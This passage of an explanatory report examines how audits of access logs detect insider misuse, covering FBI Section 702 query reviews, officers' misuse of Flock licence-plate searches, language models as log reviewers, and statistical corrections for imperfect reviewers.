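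ELICIT could still be very useful for choosing whom to review. Reviewers who picked 24 of the 1,548 users at random would have a 1.6% chance of including the insider, compared with 84% using ELICIT, for a similar amount of work. Maloof and Stephens reported that analysts could quickly clear the false alarms using the background information the system displayed. They also argued that organisations worried about spies would tolerate many more false alarms than other users of detection software. But a manager who treats a flag as an accusation will be wrong about 96% of the time, and especially often about administrative staff.

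### Why tests on synthetic data can mislead

Researchers rarely get real logs in which the misuse has been identified. Agrafiotis and colleagues blame privacy rules and organisations' reluctance to report incidents. They say that most published detectors were tested on synthetic data, and that researchers who do have real logs usually insert the malicious activity themselves. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* likewise reports that research on medical records rarely includes tests on real audit logs.

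When a test inserts staged misuse, as the ELICIT test did, the detection rate depends on how well the actors imitated real insiders. The false-positive rate is more believable, because real employees produced the rest of the activity. Some of the "false" alarms might have been real misuse that nobody had discovered.

With a fully synthetic log, both rates depend on how the designer simulates behavior. If the simulated staff keep regular hours and the simulated thief downloads files at midnight, a detector will score well by learning to tell the two simulations apart. Real employees work odd hours, cover for colleagues and change projects, all of which can look suspicious.

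The Oxford researchers saw the gap when they moved from synthetic logs to the technology company's. Their largest synthetic test had 300 employees in five roles and 20,000 log entries a day. The company's file logs had more than 750,000 entries a day, which they cut to 44,000 by keeping only those from logged-in users. Some of their measures of unusual behaviour no longer applied, so they had to define new ones. Their first run, on a single month, produced about 4,000 alerts about 3,000 people. After they tailored the software to the company's main worries, the number fell to about 2,700.

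A good result on synthetic data shows a method might be worth trying, but it doesn't provide a reliable value of d or f for the base-rate calculation, where a small change in the false-positive rate changes the answer a lot.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model could read far more of a log than people can, and it could compare the justification a user typed with what the user opened. But many of the published scores come from synthetic data. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes Audit-LLM, which uses three language-model agents together to detect insider threats. Its accuracy was 96.1% and 95.9% on two versions of CERT, a synthetic data set from Carnegie Mellon University, and 93.1% on another data set.

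Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure when misuse is rare. If 1% of the records are misuse, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used a log with that 1% share. Language models both wrote and judged the log's entries, and misuse written by a model may be easier for a model to detect than real misuse.

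*RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several language models vote on whether a log entry is malicious. Each model's vote is weighted by how well it did in earlier tests, and models that did poorly have no vote. The system reduced manual log review by about 90% at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. That figure measures workload and is little evidence of how much misuse the system missed, since discarding 90% of records at random would reduce review just as much.

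*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading language models on system logs from 51 scenarios, some with simulated attacks and some entirely harmless. Several models recognised data theft well, with few false alarms. On the other tasks, the models often mistook harmless activity for an attack, and unusual file names and bursts of activity seemed to trigger these false alarms. Larger models were not always better than smaller ones. When a model identified a real attack, its explanation was usually accurate.

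These scenarios are only a partial guide to insider misuse. An attack often leaves technical traces, such as a program that restarts itself after a reboot, but a nurse reading her neighbour's file leaves the same traces as a nurse doing her job. A language model, like a human reviewer, needs appointment records and rosters to tell the two apart.

An organisation can measure a language model's performance on its own log with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Suppose the model reads all 100,000 records and flags 1,000, and human reviewers then read 500 of the flagged records and 500 of the other 99,000. Ten misuses found among the flagged records would count as 20, and one found among the unflagged records would count as 198. The estimate would be that the model caught 20 of 218 misuses, or about 9%. This figure is unreliable because it depends heavily on one finding, but that finding would still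 be a good reason not to let the model clear records on its own.

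## What have audits of the FBI's surveillance searches shown?

Between 2016 and 2024, government reviewers went from checking a fraction of the FBI's searches of foreign-intelligence data to checking every search in one sensitive category. The published results show that a full review finds more problems than a partial one but still misses some.

### Section 702 and its auditors

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets the US government collect the electronic communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. If one of those foreigners writes to an American, the government collects that exchange too. According to NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026), the government says most of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing rely on material collected under Section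 702.

FBI staff search their share of the data by name, telephone number, e-mail address or other term. A US-person search uses a term that identifies an American (in law, roughly a citizen or permanent resident). To meet the legal standard for any search, the user must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and design it to avoid retrieving much else. Between 1,500 and 2,500 insiders ran such searches in the year from April 2024.

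Two offices audit the FBI's surveillance searches. One is the National Security Division (NSD) of the Department of Justice (DOJ), whose lawyers work outside the FBI and must report every breach they find to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme. These lawyers cannot use the FBI's search systems, so they work from logs that the FBI sends them. The other is the FBI's own Office of Internal Auditing, which dates from 2020. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the DOJ's Office of the Inspector General, examined the work of both offices.

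### Partial reviews, 2016 to 2023

NSD found few problems in the law's early years. From about 2016 it found more and more noncompliant searches and blamed many of them on "fundamental misunderstandings" of the legal standard. For example, some staff ran searches to vet whole groups of people, with one shared reason and no specific facts about each person.

A batch tool made this much worse by letting a user search for many terms at once under a single reason, so one bad decision could produce thousands of noncompliant searches. FBI staff ran batch searches on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign in one case, and searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020 in another.

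A random 1% sample of all search records would almost certainly have exposed the donor searches, since it would have included about 190 of them. But NSD reviewed offices in rotation, so it could miss a whole batch of searches if it did not review the office that ran them for that period. Batches also make error rates hard to compare between years.

In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. It also criticised the FBI's records because FBI staff, unlike analysts at the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center, did not have to write down why they expected a US-person search to find foreign intelligence. This left NSD with little to check a search against.

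From 2019 the FBI's systems required users to give a reason before reading the results of a US-person search, but users could pick the reason from a list. One option was that the person had been in contact with a surveillance target. In September 2021 the court wrote that it was "questionable how effectively" this menu produced the written facts that the rules required. This doubt was justified, because a reviewer who sees only a listed reason learns what kind of search the user claims to have made but has no particular fact to check. That autumn the FBI made users type the facts themselves.

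The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to below 1% in the year from April 2024. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thinks that having users type their reasons for searches probably helped, by making them think about the standard and making searches easier to check. The office did not try to measure how much this helped, because the FBI changed several other things at around the same time. In summer 2021, the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, after many users had searched the data without realising. It also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, and later for all batches.

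The FBI's internal auditors found a similar improvement. They judged that 82% of the 2,159 searches they sampled from the year ending in March 2021 met the legal standard, compared with 96% of the 558 they sampled from July 2021 to March 2022. Those samples also included searches of data collected under other surveillance powers, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with NSD's.

Some users found ways around the new rule. Until September 2023, they could run a search first and give the reason before opening the results, and NSD found several cases in which people had read the results without ever giving one. The FBI then made users enter the reason before the search would run. One employee had avoided giving a reason by labelling a US-person search as a non-US-person search. The FBI's change did not remove the incentive to mislabel searches this way, since those labelled non-US-person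 still need no written reason.

In 2023 the court found the FBI's progress encouraging. It also noted that NSD could examine only a fraction of the searches, so serious violations might have gone undetected.

### Full review of labelled searches

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act required an FBI lawyer or supervisor to approve almost every US-person search in advance. It also required the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, every search the FBI had labelled as a US-person search.

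NSD reviewed about 9,089 of these labelled searches from the following year, or roughly 175 a week, and found 127 (1.4%) noncompliant.

| NSD's finding | Searches |
|---|---|
| Complied with all the search rules | 8,962 |
| Failed the legal standard because of a typing error | 37 |
| Failed the legal standard because the search was too broad | 13 |
| Failed the legal standard because the facts did not justify it | 18 |
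| Met the legal standard but broke a procedural rule | 59 |

A typing error counts as a failure of the legal standard because the user has no facts about whatever the misspelt term refers to. In 12 of the 13 searches that were too broad, the user had approval for a narrower search and forgot to apply the limit. Of the 59 procedural failures, 49 were searches without a lawyer's approval, and 23 of those were in the first two months of the new rule. The 18 searches without enough facts, about 0.2% of the total, come closest to the improper searching that had worried the court.

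Nearly all of the improper searches seem to have been honest mistakes. The FBI judged more than 800 cases under its disciplinary procedure for searches between June 2023 and November 2024, and found negligence in six. It referred one employee, who had run searches about members of media organisations without the required approval, for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. The low error rate is therefore good evidence that staff now follow the rules more closely, but weak evidence about deliberate misuse.

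Reviewing every search also leaves unknown the probability that a reviewer will recognize an improper one. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on NSD's legal judgments and did not re-examine individual searches, so the 98.6% compliance rate is the share of searches in which NSD found nothing wrong.

The FBI's internal auditors were reviewing the same searches, and comparing two independent reviews can help estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose one team finds 100 violations, the other finds 80, and 64 appear on both lists. The second team has caught 64% of the first team's cases. If it catches the same share of all violations, there are 80 ÷ 0.64, or 125, in total. The two teams have found 116 between them, so they have missed about nine.

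The real reviews cannot be used for this calculation. The inspector general's staff judged a direct comparison impractical because the two offices had different aims and each one's assessments could affect the other's. Even with fully separate teams, the estimate would be too low if both teams believed the same convincing but false reason.

### US-person searches with the wrong label

The full review covered only searches that users had labelled as US-person searches. In 2021, NSD had found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches, over 90% of which were US-person searches labelled as something else. Searches mislabelled this way usually get neither the lawyer's approval nor the full review.

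To look for such cases, NSD drew a random sample of 498 searches that users had labelled as non-US-person searches in May and June 2024. Four were noncompliant, including two that were mislabelled US-person searches. Two in 498 is 0.4%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is about 0.05% to 1.4%, assuming each search was equally likely to be selected.

Across that range, every 100,000 searches labelled as non-US-person would include between about 50 and 1,400 mislabelled US-person searches. A million could include as many as 14,000, which is more than all the searches labelled as US-person that NSD reviewed. In that case, NSD's full review of the searches labelled as US-person would have covered less than half of the actual US-person searches.

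NSD also reviewed 10,667 searches labeled as non-US-person at 18 field offices and one headquarters division. It found 149 noncompliant, including 64 US-person searches that were mislabeled. Those 64 were 0.6% of the searches reviewed, which is within the random sample's range.

A few people had a large effect on these results. One user ran 43 of the 149 noncompliant searches to find spam and mark it as uninteresting. The court approved new rules in September 2024 that allow such searches. One user who followed outdated guidance ran 37 of the 66 mislabelled US-person searches in the random sample and office reviews combined. Without those 37, the mislabelling rate would fall from about 0.6% to 0.3%. A review of 10,667 searches is therefore less precise than its size suggests.

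### The filter that left no search record

Some searches had no label because the system did not record them as searches. The FBI's main search system had a filter for communications with surveillance targets. A user could choose a target's phone number or email address, see a list of the people in contact with it, and select one to read that person's communications. If the person was American, this amounted to a US-person search, but the system did not require approval or a reason, and it did not record each use of the filter.

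NSD learned of the filter in about August 2024. Its lawyers sometimes watch FBI staff use the system during office reviews and training, and have periodically found functions that break the rules. Reading more of the log would not have revealed the problem. NSD studied the filter for several months and concluded that using it counted as searching. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, changed it so that each use created a record and prompted the usual questions, and later switched it back on.

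NSD argued that if the original search was proper, most searches through the filter would probably have met the legal standard too, because they only narrowed the results. That is plausible, but NSD had no past records to check it against. Narrowing can also change which rules apply. For example, selecting an American from the list after a proper search about a foreigner required a written reason and a lawyer's approval.

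The internal auditors also lacked logs from a second, much less used system until March 2025, although they had set out to audit all US-person searches from April 2024.

### How the government and its critics read the numbers

The government's published totals fell dramatically after 2021. Each covers a year from December to November.

| Year ending in November | Reported US-person searches by the FBI |
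|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The total for 2024 is smaller than the 9,089 searches NSD reviewed because it leaves out repeat searches for the same term and covers different months. The peak in 2021 came mostly from large batches of searches in one investigation of foreign hackers.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be conducting the widespread noncompliant searches of a few years earlier. It warned that one year of data was too little to show that the improvement would last. But NEPM reported that Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman who had voted against the previous renewal, said he thought the reforms were working.

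Critics reject this reading in *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article on the national security law website Just Security. They argue that nobody knows the true search totals or compliance rates for 2024 and 2025, because the FBI did not record searches made through the filter. Figures for earlier years may also be incomplete, because it is unclear how long the FBI had used the filter. They also worry that other systems may contain similar tools that nobody has noticed.

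They are right about the missing records, which could change the recent totals a lot. If 2,000 users had each made three unrecorded US-person searches through the filter in 2024, the real number would have been more than double the reported one. But the filter probably doesn't explain the much larger fall after 2021. That fall began just after the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, a change that would prevent a huge number of accidental searches.

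Just Security also notes that the FBI changed its counting method, from the number of searches to something closer to the number of Americans it searched for. The old method gave totals of up to 3.4 million for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022. The table's figures for both years are lower, which suggests that the whole table uses the new method and that the change did not cause the decline.

The critics' main objection is that the Constitution, in their view, requires a judge's approval before the government searches for an American's communications. An audit after the fact cannot provide that approval, even if the log is complete and every search complied with the rules. The critics add that the lower search totals make warrants more practical, because the government used to argue that the courts could not handle so many applications.

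### What the reviews cost

NSD and the FBI's internal auditors duplicated much of each other's work, since both examined every labelled search and could contact the same user with questions. NSD tried to limit this by consulting the internal auditors' worksheet before it wrote to anyone. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that NSD keep reviewing every labelled search, because NSD is independent of the FBI and has to report violations to the court. It suggested that the internal auditors instead sample these searches or concentrate on matters that NSD does not cover. This seems sensible, especially if the auditors use the time saved to look for US-person searches with the wrong label.

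The internal office was also understaffed. Its national security unit had three full-time employees, three contract auditors and more than a dozen vacancies. It had put forward candidates for some of the vacancies before a government hiring freeze in January 2025. The auditors' contract was due to end in 2026, which would halve the unit's staff. The office's head resigned in April 2025, after the FBI had decided to eliminate the head's position and move the office into another division.

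FBI witnesses also described "audit fatigue", a drawback that is harder to measure. They said that some colleagues avoided legitimate searches because of the forms, the questions afterwards and the fear of punishment, which staff nicknamed "FISA jail". Approval for searches about politicians or journalists could take weeks or months. Several witnesses feared that the FBI would miss a serious threat because someone had decided a search was not worth the trouble.

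The evidence for this is weak. None of the users the inspector general's staff interviewed said they were reluctant to search; they had only heard of others who were. None of the three bodies (the FBI, NSD and the inspector general's staff) had analysed why the numbers fell. One mid-sized field office had required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all Section 702 searches since June 2023, including those about foreigners. Its lawyers did not find the work unreasonable, and its agents liked having a record to protect them if someone later questioned a search.

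The reported number of searches also rose by about a third in 2025, which doesn't suggest that staff were growing steadily more afraid to search. Some of the rise may have occurred because the repaired filter had begun to record its searches.

Just Security cites audit fatigue as another reason to require warrants. It argues that a court would refuse an application that was too weak, so the agent would have no reason to fear discipline. Warrants might reduce that fear but probably not the paperwork, since a court application is likely to take longer than the FBI's approval form.

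### What happened to the audit duty

Under the 2024 act, the audit duty would end on 20 April 2026, or earlier if the attorney general certified that the FBI had its own process for auditing these searches. It is unclear whether NSD has continued to review every labelled search since then. It may well have, because it also reviews all the US-person searches that CIA and National Counterterrorism Center staff identify.

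Section 702 was due to expire on the same day. Congress first extended the deadline by ten days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). On 29 April the House of Representatives voted 235 to 191 to renew the law until 2029. The House bill would have kept a form of full review by having the Office of the Director of National Intelligence check every FBI US-person search each month, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that attempts at another temporary extension also failed. The law expired that month.

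The surveillance has continued anyway, because court orders allow the agencies to keep collecting until 17 March 2027. In November 2026, some senior Democrats were pressing for a renewal before the new Congress took office, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Opponents led by Senator Ron Wyden, who have long sought a warrant requirement, were demanding major reforms first.

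## What can an audit find when the stated reason is false?

The FBI's reviewers judged a search largely by the reason the user had given, so they could have missed a convincing lie even in a full review. People who look up a former partner, for example, rarely state that as their reason. The earlier calculations of sample size assumed that reviewers would detect every false reason.

### Adding recognition to the formula

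Let f be the sampling fraction and s the recognition probability. If the log is complete, each misuse comes to light with probability fs. For an insider with m misuses:

P(at least one recognised) ≈ 1 − (1 − fs)^m

The table uses the familiar log of 100,000 records, a 1% sample, and an insider with 100 misuses.

| Recognition probability | Chance of catching the insider | Upper limit on the misuse rate after a clean sample |
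|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 39.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 3% |

The last column uses the rule of three with ns in place of n. Reviewers who recognise one misuse in ten learn about as much from 1,000 clean records as perfect reviewers would learn from 100. At that detection rate, a clean sample of 1,000 is compatible with nearly 3,000 misuses in the month.

### Why reading more may not help

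The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that each record gives reviewers an independent chance to recognize a false reason. An insider who has found an excuse that works will probably use it again, and a reviewer who has accepted it once will probably accept it again.

Suppose that reviewers always see through the reasons given by one insider in ten and never see through those given by the other nine. The average recognition probability is still 0.1, but the chance of catching an insider with 100 misuses is very different.

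| Sampling fraction | Fresh chance with each record | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 63.4% | 10% |
| 100% | over 99.9% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, detection cannot exceed the share of insiders whose reasons the reviewers can recognise as false. Real audits probably fall between the two columns, since a second reviewer sometimes notices what the first one missed. But an organisation that suspects its insiders of lying should use any extra review time to check reasons more thoroughly before using it to read more of them.

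### Correcting the misuse rate

Reviewers who miss some misuse will underestimate how common it is, and reviewers who wrongly suspect honest colleagues will push the estimate the other way. Let r be the share of sampled records that reviewers mark as misuse, p the true share, and e the chance that they wrongly mark a proper record. Then r = sp + e(1 − p), which rearranges to:

p = (r − e) / (s − e)

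This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct the results of imperfect screening tests. If reviewers mark 30 of 1,000 records as misuse, recognise half of all misuse, and wrongly mark 1% of proper records, the estimated rate of misuse is 0.02 / 0.49, or about 4.1%. The correction doubles the margin of error, from about 1.1 percentage points to 2.2, even if s and e are known exactly.

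When misuse is rare, the estimate depends heavily on e. If the reviewers wrongly marked 2% of proper records, the estimate would fall to 2.1%. If they wrongly marked 3%, all 30 marks could be mistakes.

Atlanta's police department audited 115,578 searches of a licence-plate database and identified 79 for further investigation. The other 99.93% were simply not flagged, though 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) reported that they were within policy. If the audit detected half of all misuse and raised no false alarms, the log contained about 158 misuses. If it detected a tenth, the log contained about 790. The 79 flags could also all be false alarms, at a rate of one per 1,463 proper searches. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (2026) reported that the city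 stressed that a flag did not necessarily mean a violation.

### What exposed the licence-plate cases

The Atlanta database belongs to Flock Safety, a company whose roadside cameras record passing cars across the United States. An officer can enter a plate number and a reason, without a warrant, and see where the cameras have recorded the car. *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, counted at least 50 officers whom the authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, most of them Flock's. In 26 of the cases, police or prosecutors said the officers had spied on current or former partners, an ex's new partner, or women they wanted to meet.

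In 2025 a Milwaukee officer searched for his partner's license plate 124 times and the plate of the partner's ex 55 times, over about two months. He gave the reason "investigation" every time, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* (2026). A Wisconsin Examiner analysis found that this was the most common reason Wisconsin police gave in the first half of that year. A 1% sample of searches would have had about an 83% chance of including at least one of his 179, but the reviewer would have seen the same reason that honest officers gave.

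One of the people he was tracking exposed him by looking up their own plate on a website that publishes police search logs. The department had an audit system and admitted that it had failed, according to TMJ4's *Milwaukee police restrict license plate reader access, update audit policies*. The officer resigned and received a year's probation. Prosecutors later filed charges of similar misconduct against the detective who had investigated him, as Mother Jones' *Police keep losing their jobs for using Flock cameras to stalk people* (2026) reported.

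According to search logs, the police chief in Braselton, Georgia, looked up the plates of a former girlfriend and her daughter about 600 times. He searched for the former girlfriend's car for about 13 months, with many of the searches between midnight and 4 a.m. He told her he had looked only once, but she learned otherwise when she heard about a similar website on the local news. State agents arrested the chief, who died before trial. In Katy, Texas, an ex-wife's complaint led to charges against an officer over five months of searches that began in November 2024, according to FOX 26's *Former Katy police officer charged with stalking, misuse of official information*.

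Investigators in Sunnyside, Washington, say that a police officer searched for one license plate 189 times in just under a year, often giving case numbers unrelated to the plate (Hogencamp, 2026, *Sunnyside police officer accused of Flock misuse*). A journalist exposed the case by finding the searches in public records and e-mailing the department ten months after the last one.

Audits did better once they looked for patterns. In April 2026 Flock introduced Audit Assistance, a tool that alerts supervisors to unusual activity. An alert in Shively, Kentucky, led to an officer's arrest the next day. According to KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*, he had made 2,048 searches between January and May for two cars registered to his child's mother, and had listed a drug investigation as the reason. But the alert came months after the searches had ended.

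An internal audit in Jackson County, Indiana, found that a deputy had allegedly searched for his girlfriend's license plate more than 2,000 times in seven months. He gave "city planning/traffic analysis" as the reason, although nobody had assigned him either task, according to WRGA's *Ex-Indiana deputy charged with felony for allegedly using Flock cameras* (2026). An audit in Mooresville, North Carolina, found 31 searches in which an officer allegedly tracked her boyfriend's ex-wife. She gave motor vehicle infractions as the reason for most of them, according to ABC News' *Officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (2026).

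These audits worked because the number of searches does not depend on the reason given for them. A 1% sample would have included about 20 of the Shively officer's searches. A reviewer who read them one at a time might have accepted "drug investigation" as the reason for each. Pulling up every search for the same plate would have shown that one patrol officer had searched for each car roughly a thousand times. Reviewers should therefore check a user's other searches for the same person even when the sampled record looks proper.

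Counting is much weaker against someone who searches only a few times. The Marshall Project (2026) reported that an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, was charged over five searches and has pleaded not guilty. A 1% sample would have had about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. A single search can also do serious harm. An officer in Charlotte, North Carolina, allegedly looked up one license plate for a suspected drug dealer and told him that his customer was an undercover officer, according to WSOC-TV's *SBI* (2026).

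Alerts also flag a lot of legitimate work. Police in McDonough, Georgia, reviewed 32 flagged searches and judged all of them legitimate, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No misuse of Flock cameras in McDonough, audit reveals*. FOX6's *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse* (2026) reported that the city's audit for April 2026 listed 24 unusual uses, several of which concerned a homicide suspect, a drug trafficker and the abduction of a five-year-old. Detectives who urgently need to find a car search for it repeatedly, as stalkers do. But the same approach led Milwaukee to investigate two more officers, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee police defend Flock cameras amid misuse investigations*.

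### How much misuse is still hidden?

In May 2026 a Flock spokesperson said there had been fewer than 15 misuse cases among 140,000 users. By early August the Washington Post had found 46 cases involving Flock. By early September local reporters had counted just under 50 incidents in Georgia alone, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse* (2026). The counts may use different definitions, but they probably rose so quickly more because departments started looking than because officers' behavior suddenly got worse. Some of the Georgia cases that surfaced after Flock released its new audit tool involved searches from 2024 and 2025, according to Croft's *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (2026).

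The number of known cases doesn't show how rare misuse is, because there is little reason to think that nearly all misuse has been found. One of Flock's investors nonetheless called the known cases "an infinitesimally small number" compared with the hundreds of thousands of officers in the country. Only about a quarter of agencies had turned on Audit Assistance by early August, although Flock has since made it compulsory. The Hall County sheriff's office in Georgia reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85 as suspicious. Seven employees were then fired or resigned under investigation, according to CBS News' *Georgia sheriff criticizes Flock after audit ends with deputies fired*. The 11% flagged there can't be used to estimate the national rate either, since the office may have picked those searches because they looked odd.

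### Four levels of checking

An organisation can raise the recognition probability by checking reasons more thoroughly, at a higher cost per record.

| What the reviewer establishes | Cost | Power against a false reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reason is present | Almost nothing, because software can require it | None |
| The reason is plausible | Seconds to a minute | Exposes jokes and reasons that do not fit the user's job |
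| The reason matches an independent record, such as a case file, ticket or duty roster | Minutes, or hours if records are scattered | Exposes invented work, if someone opens the record |
| A supervisor or the person searched for confirms the reason | Other people's time, and sometimes a delay | High, if the person asked is honest and knows the facts |

Flock's logs show how little the first level achieves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that officers had filled the compulsory reason field with "LMAO", "idk" and random keystrokes, and had entered "TBD" in more than 6,300 searches. Flock has since replaced free text with a list of offences, according to International Business Times' *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'*. The foundation objects that a list makes improper searches look uniform and respectable.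 The objection seems right, because a reviewer who sees "LMAO" at least knows to ask about that search. The FBI moved in the opposite direction, from a list to typed facts.

A plausibility check might have stopped the Indiana deputy if the reviewer knew that he did no city planning. It would not have caught the false reasons given in Milwaukee ("investigation") and Shively (a drug investigation), which a reviewer could detect only by checking whether the investigation existed.

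Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union wants every search to carry a criminal case number, because that would make lying harder and detection easier in a department that cares to check. The Sunnyside case shows why the checking matters. The officer often entered case numbers, which would have satisfied a rule that merely required one, but a reviewer who opened the case files would have found no mention of the plate. Milwaukee now expects a supervisor to be able to find the investigation behind each search in the department's records, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee Flock camera use questions; MPD updates policy*.

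This level works only where honest users leave records that a reviewer can compare with their searches. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, found that police there had linked less than 3% of their searches to a criminal case. A reviewer would have had nothing to compare with the rest, and could not reasonably have treated them all as suspect. Officers also make some proper searches before a case exists, for example when looking for a car in an emergency. A department could let officers add the case number the next day, then review any searches that still lack one.

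Thorough checks are worth the extra time mainly when insiders reuse the same false reason. Reviewers with 167 hours a month could spend one minute on each of 10,000 records and recognise a tenth of the misuse they see, or spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 records and recognise 80% of it. For an insider with 100 misuses, the simple formula gives a 63% chance of detection with the quick check and 55% with the thorough one. But if the insider gives the same reason every time, and a reason that passes once always passes, the quick check catches 10% of such insiders and the thorough one catches 51%.

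Gwinnett County, Georgia, has adopted the fourth level. Officers must now submit their reasons to a supervisor, who decides whether the search is needed and runs it personally. This takes a lot of staff time, and it would not have helped in Braselton, where the person in charge was running the searches. In Jerome County, Idaho, the sheriff had searched for his wife's car several times a day and said that he was checking the system's reliability. Someone outside the chain of command therefore has to review the people in charge.

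Asking the user can also reveal facts that no log contains. Auditors in Savannah, Georgia, found 983 searches under one police officer's login. She told them she did not recognise many of the names and that her husband, a federal immigration agent, had made most of the searches, according to International Business Times' *Savannah Police Officer Fired for Giving Flock Login to ICE Agent Husband*. He said all the searches were for people his agency was looking for. Even if his agency's records had confirmed this, the searches would still have been unauthorised, because Savannah did not share its data with that agency.

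### Telling people who viewed their data

The person searched for often knows that the officer is an ex-husband or a neighbour, and a reviewer does not. Like the patient at Bravis hospital, the people being tracked in Milwaukee and Braselton only had to look at the log. They did not have to judge whether "investigation" was a good reason.

Estonia offers this kind of access as a public service. Residents can log in to the state portal, see which public bodies have viewed their data in participating registers, and ask about any query they did not expect. The reviewing takes little work from the state, since each resident checks only their own records and has a strong interest in doing so.

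The chance of exposure then depends on how many people the insider has looked up. If one person in five checks their log and recognises an improper search, an insider who has snooped on ten people has an 89% chance of being noticed by at least one of them. An insider who has searched for one person 600 times has only a 20% chance, because exposure depends on whether that person checks. Record sampling is better at catching repeated searches for one person, so the two methods complement each other.

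Police can't notify everyone they search for straight away, because some of them are suspects. They could delay notice until an investigation closes, with an outside reviewer approving each delay so that officers can't use delays to hide their own searches. Notice also doesn't help people who never check, and some searches don't concern anyone who could recognise them as improper.

Flock has made this kind of discovery harder. In January 2026 it said it had begun redacting its network audit logs, which no longer show who searched or what they searched for. The redaction blocks the method that exposed the Milwaukee officer. A suspect could learn from open logs that the police are looking for his car, but a private page that shows people searches for their own plates, after a delay, would avoid most of that problem.

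### Measuring recognition with seeded test records

These calculations need a value for s. An ordinary audit cannot supply one, because the misuses that reviewers miss look like proper records in the results. A *seeded test record* is a fictitious misuse that someone outside the review team places in the queue. Since the organisation knows which records are fake, it can estimate s by counting how many of them the reviewers recognise.

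If the reviewers recognise 30 of 60 test records, the estimate of s is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 63%. For an insider with 100 misuses and a 1% sample, the simple formula gives a detection probability between 31% and 47%. Halving the interval would take about 240 test records. The organisation can spread them over a year if the reviewers and the kinds of excuse don't change much.

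The tests should include proper records that look suspicious, such as a detective's 40 searches for a murder suspect's car. The share of these that reviewers wrongly mark as improper is an estimate of e for difficult records. To estimate e for the Rogan-Gladen correction, an organisation needs a representative mix of proper records. The reviewers must not know which records are tests, and someone must remove the fakes before they reach anyone's disciplinary file or the published misuse rate.

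The main weakness is that invented misuse may be easier to spot than real misuse. The test writer has to make up a lie, and it may be a clumsy one. The fake may also lack the records that real work leaves behind, so a reviewer who checks the case file notices they are missing and gets credit for catching a lie that a real insider would have told better. The measured s would then be too high, and so would every detection probability that depends on it.

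Copying old cases does not fully solve this. If the organisation models its tests on misuse that its own audits caught, it will be testing reviewers on the kind they already recognise. It should include cases that came to light through complaints, journalists or confessions, with names and details changed. When a complaint exposes an insider, the organisation can also check the original records to see whether reviewers had read any of that person's improper searches and passed them. Even a few such cases would help check the seeded tests, because they involve real misuse rather than examples written for reviewers to find.

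## How do audits work against an insider who expects them?

The calculations so far assume that an insider misuses access at a steady rate, whatever the reviewers do. An insider who knows about the audit may misuse access less often, stop, or switch to records that reviewers rarely read.

### When misuse does not pay

Let p be the chance of being caught, F the penalty and g the gain from the misuse. Misuse does not pay when:

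p × F > g

Suppose a hospital clerk can sell one patient's details for $500, and losing the job would cost the clerk $50,000. To deter the sale, the chance of being caught has to exceed 1%. If reviewers read 2% of the log and recognise 60% of the misuse they read, the chance is 1.2% and the expected penalty is $600, so the sale isn't worth it. If a convincing false reason for opening the record halved the reviewers' chance of recognising the misuse, the expected penalty would fall to $300 and the sale would be worthwhile again.

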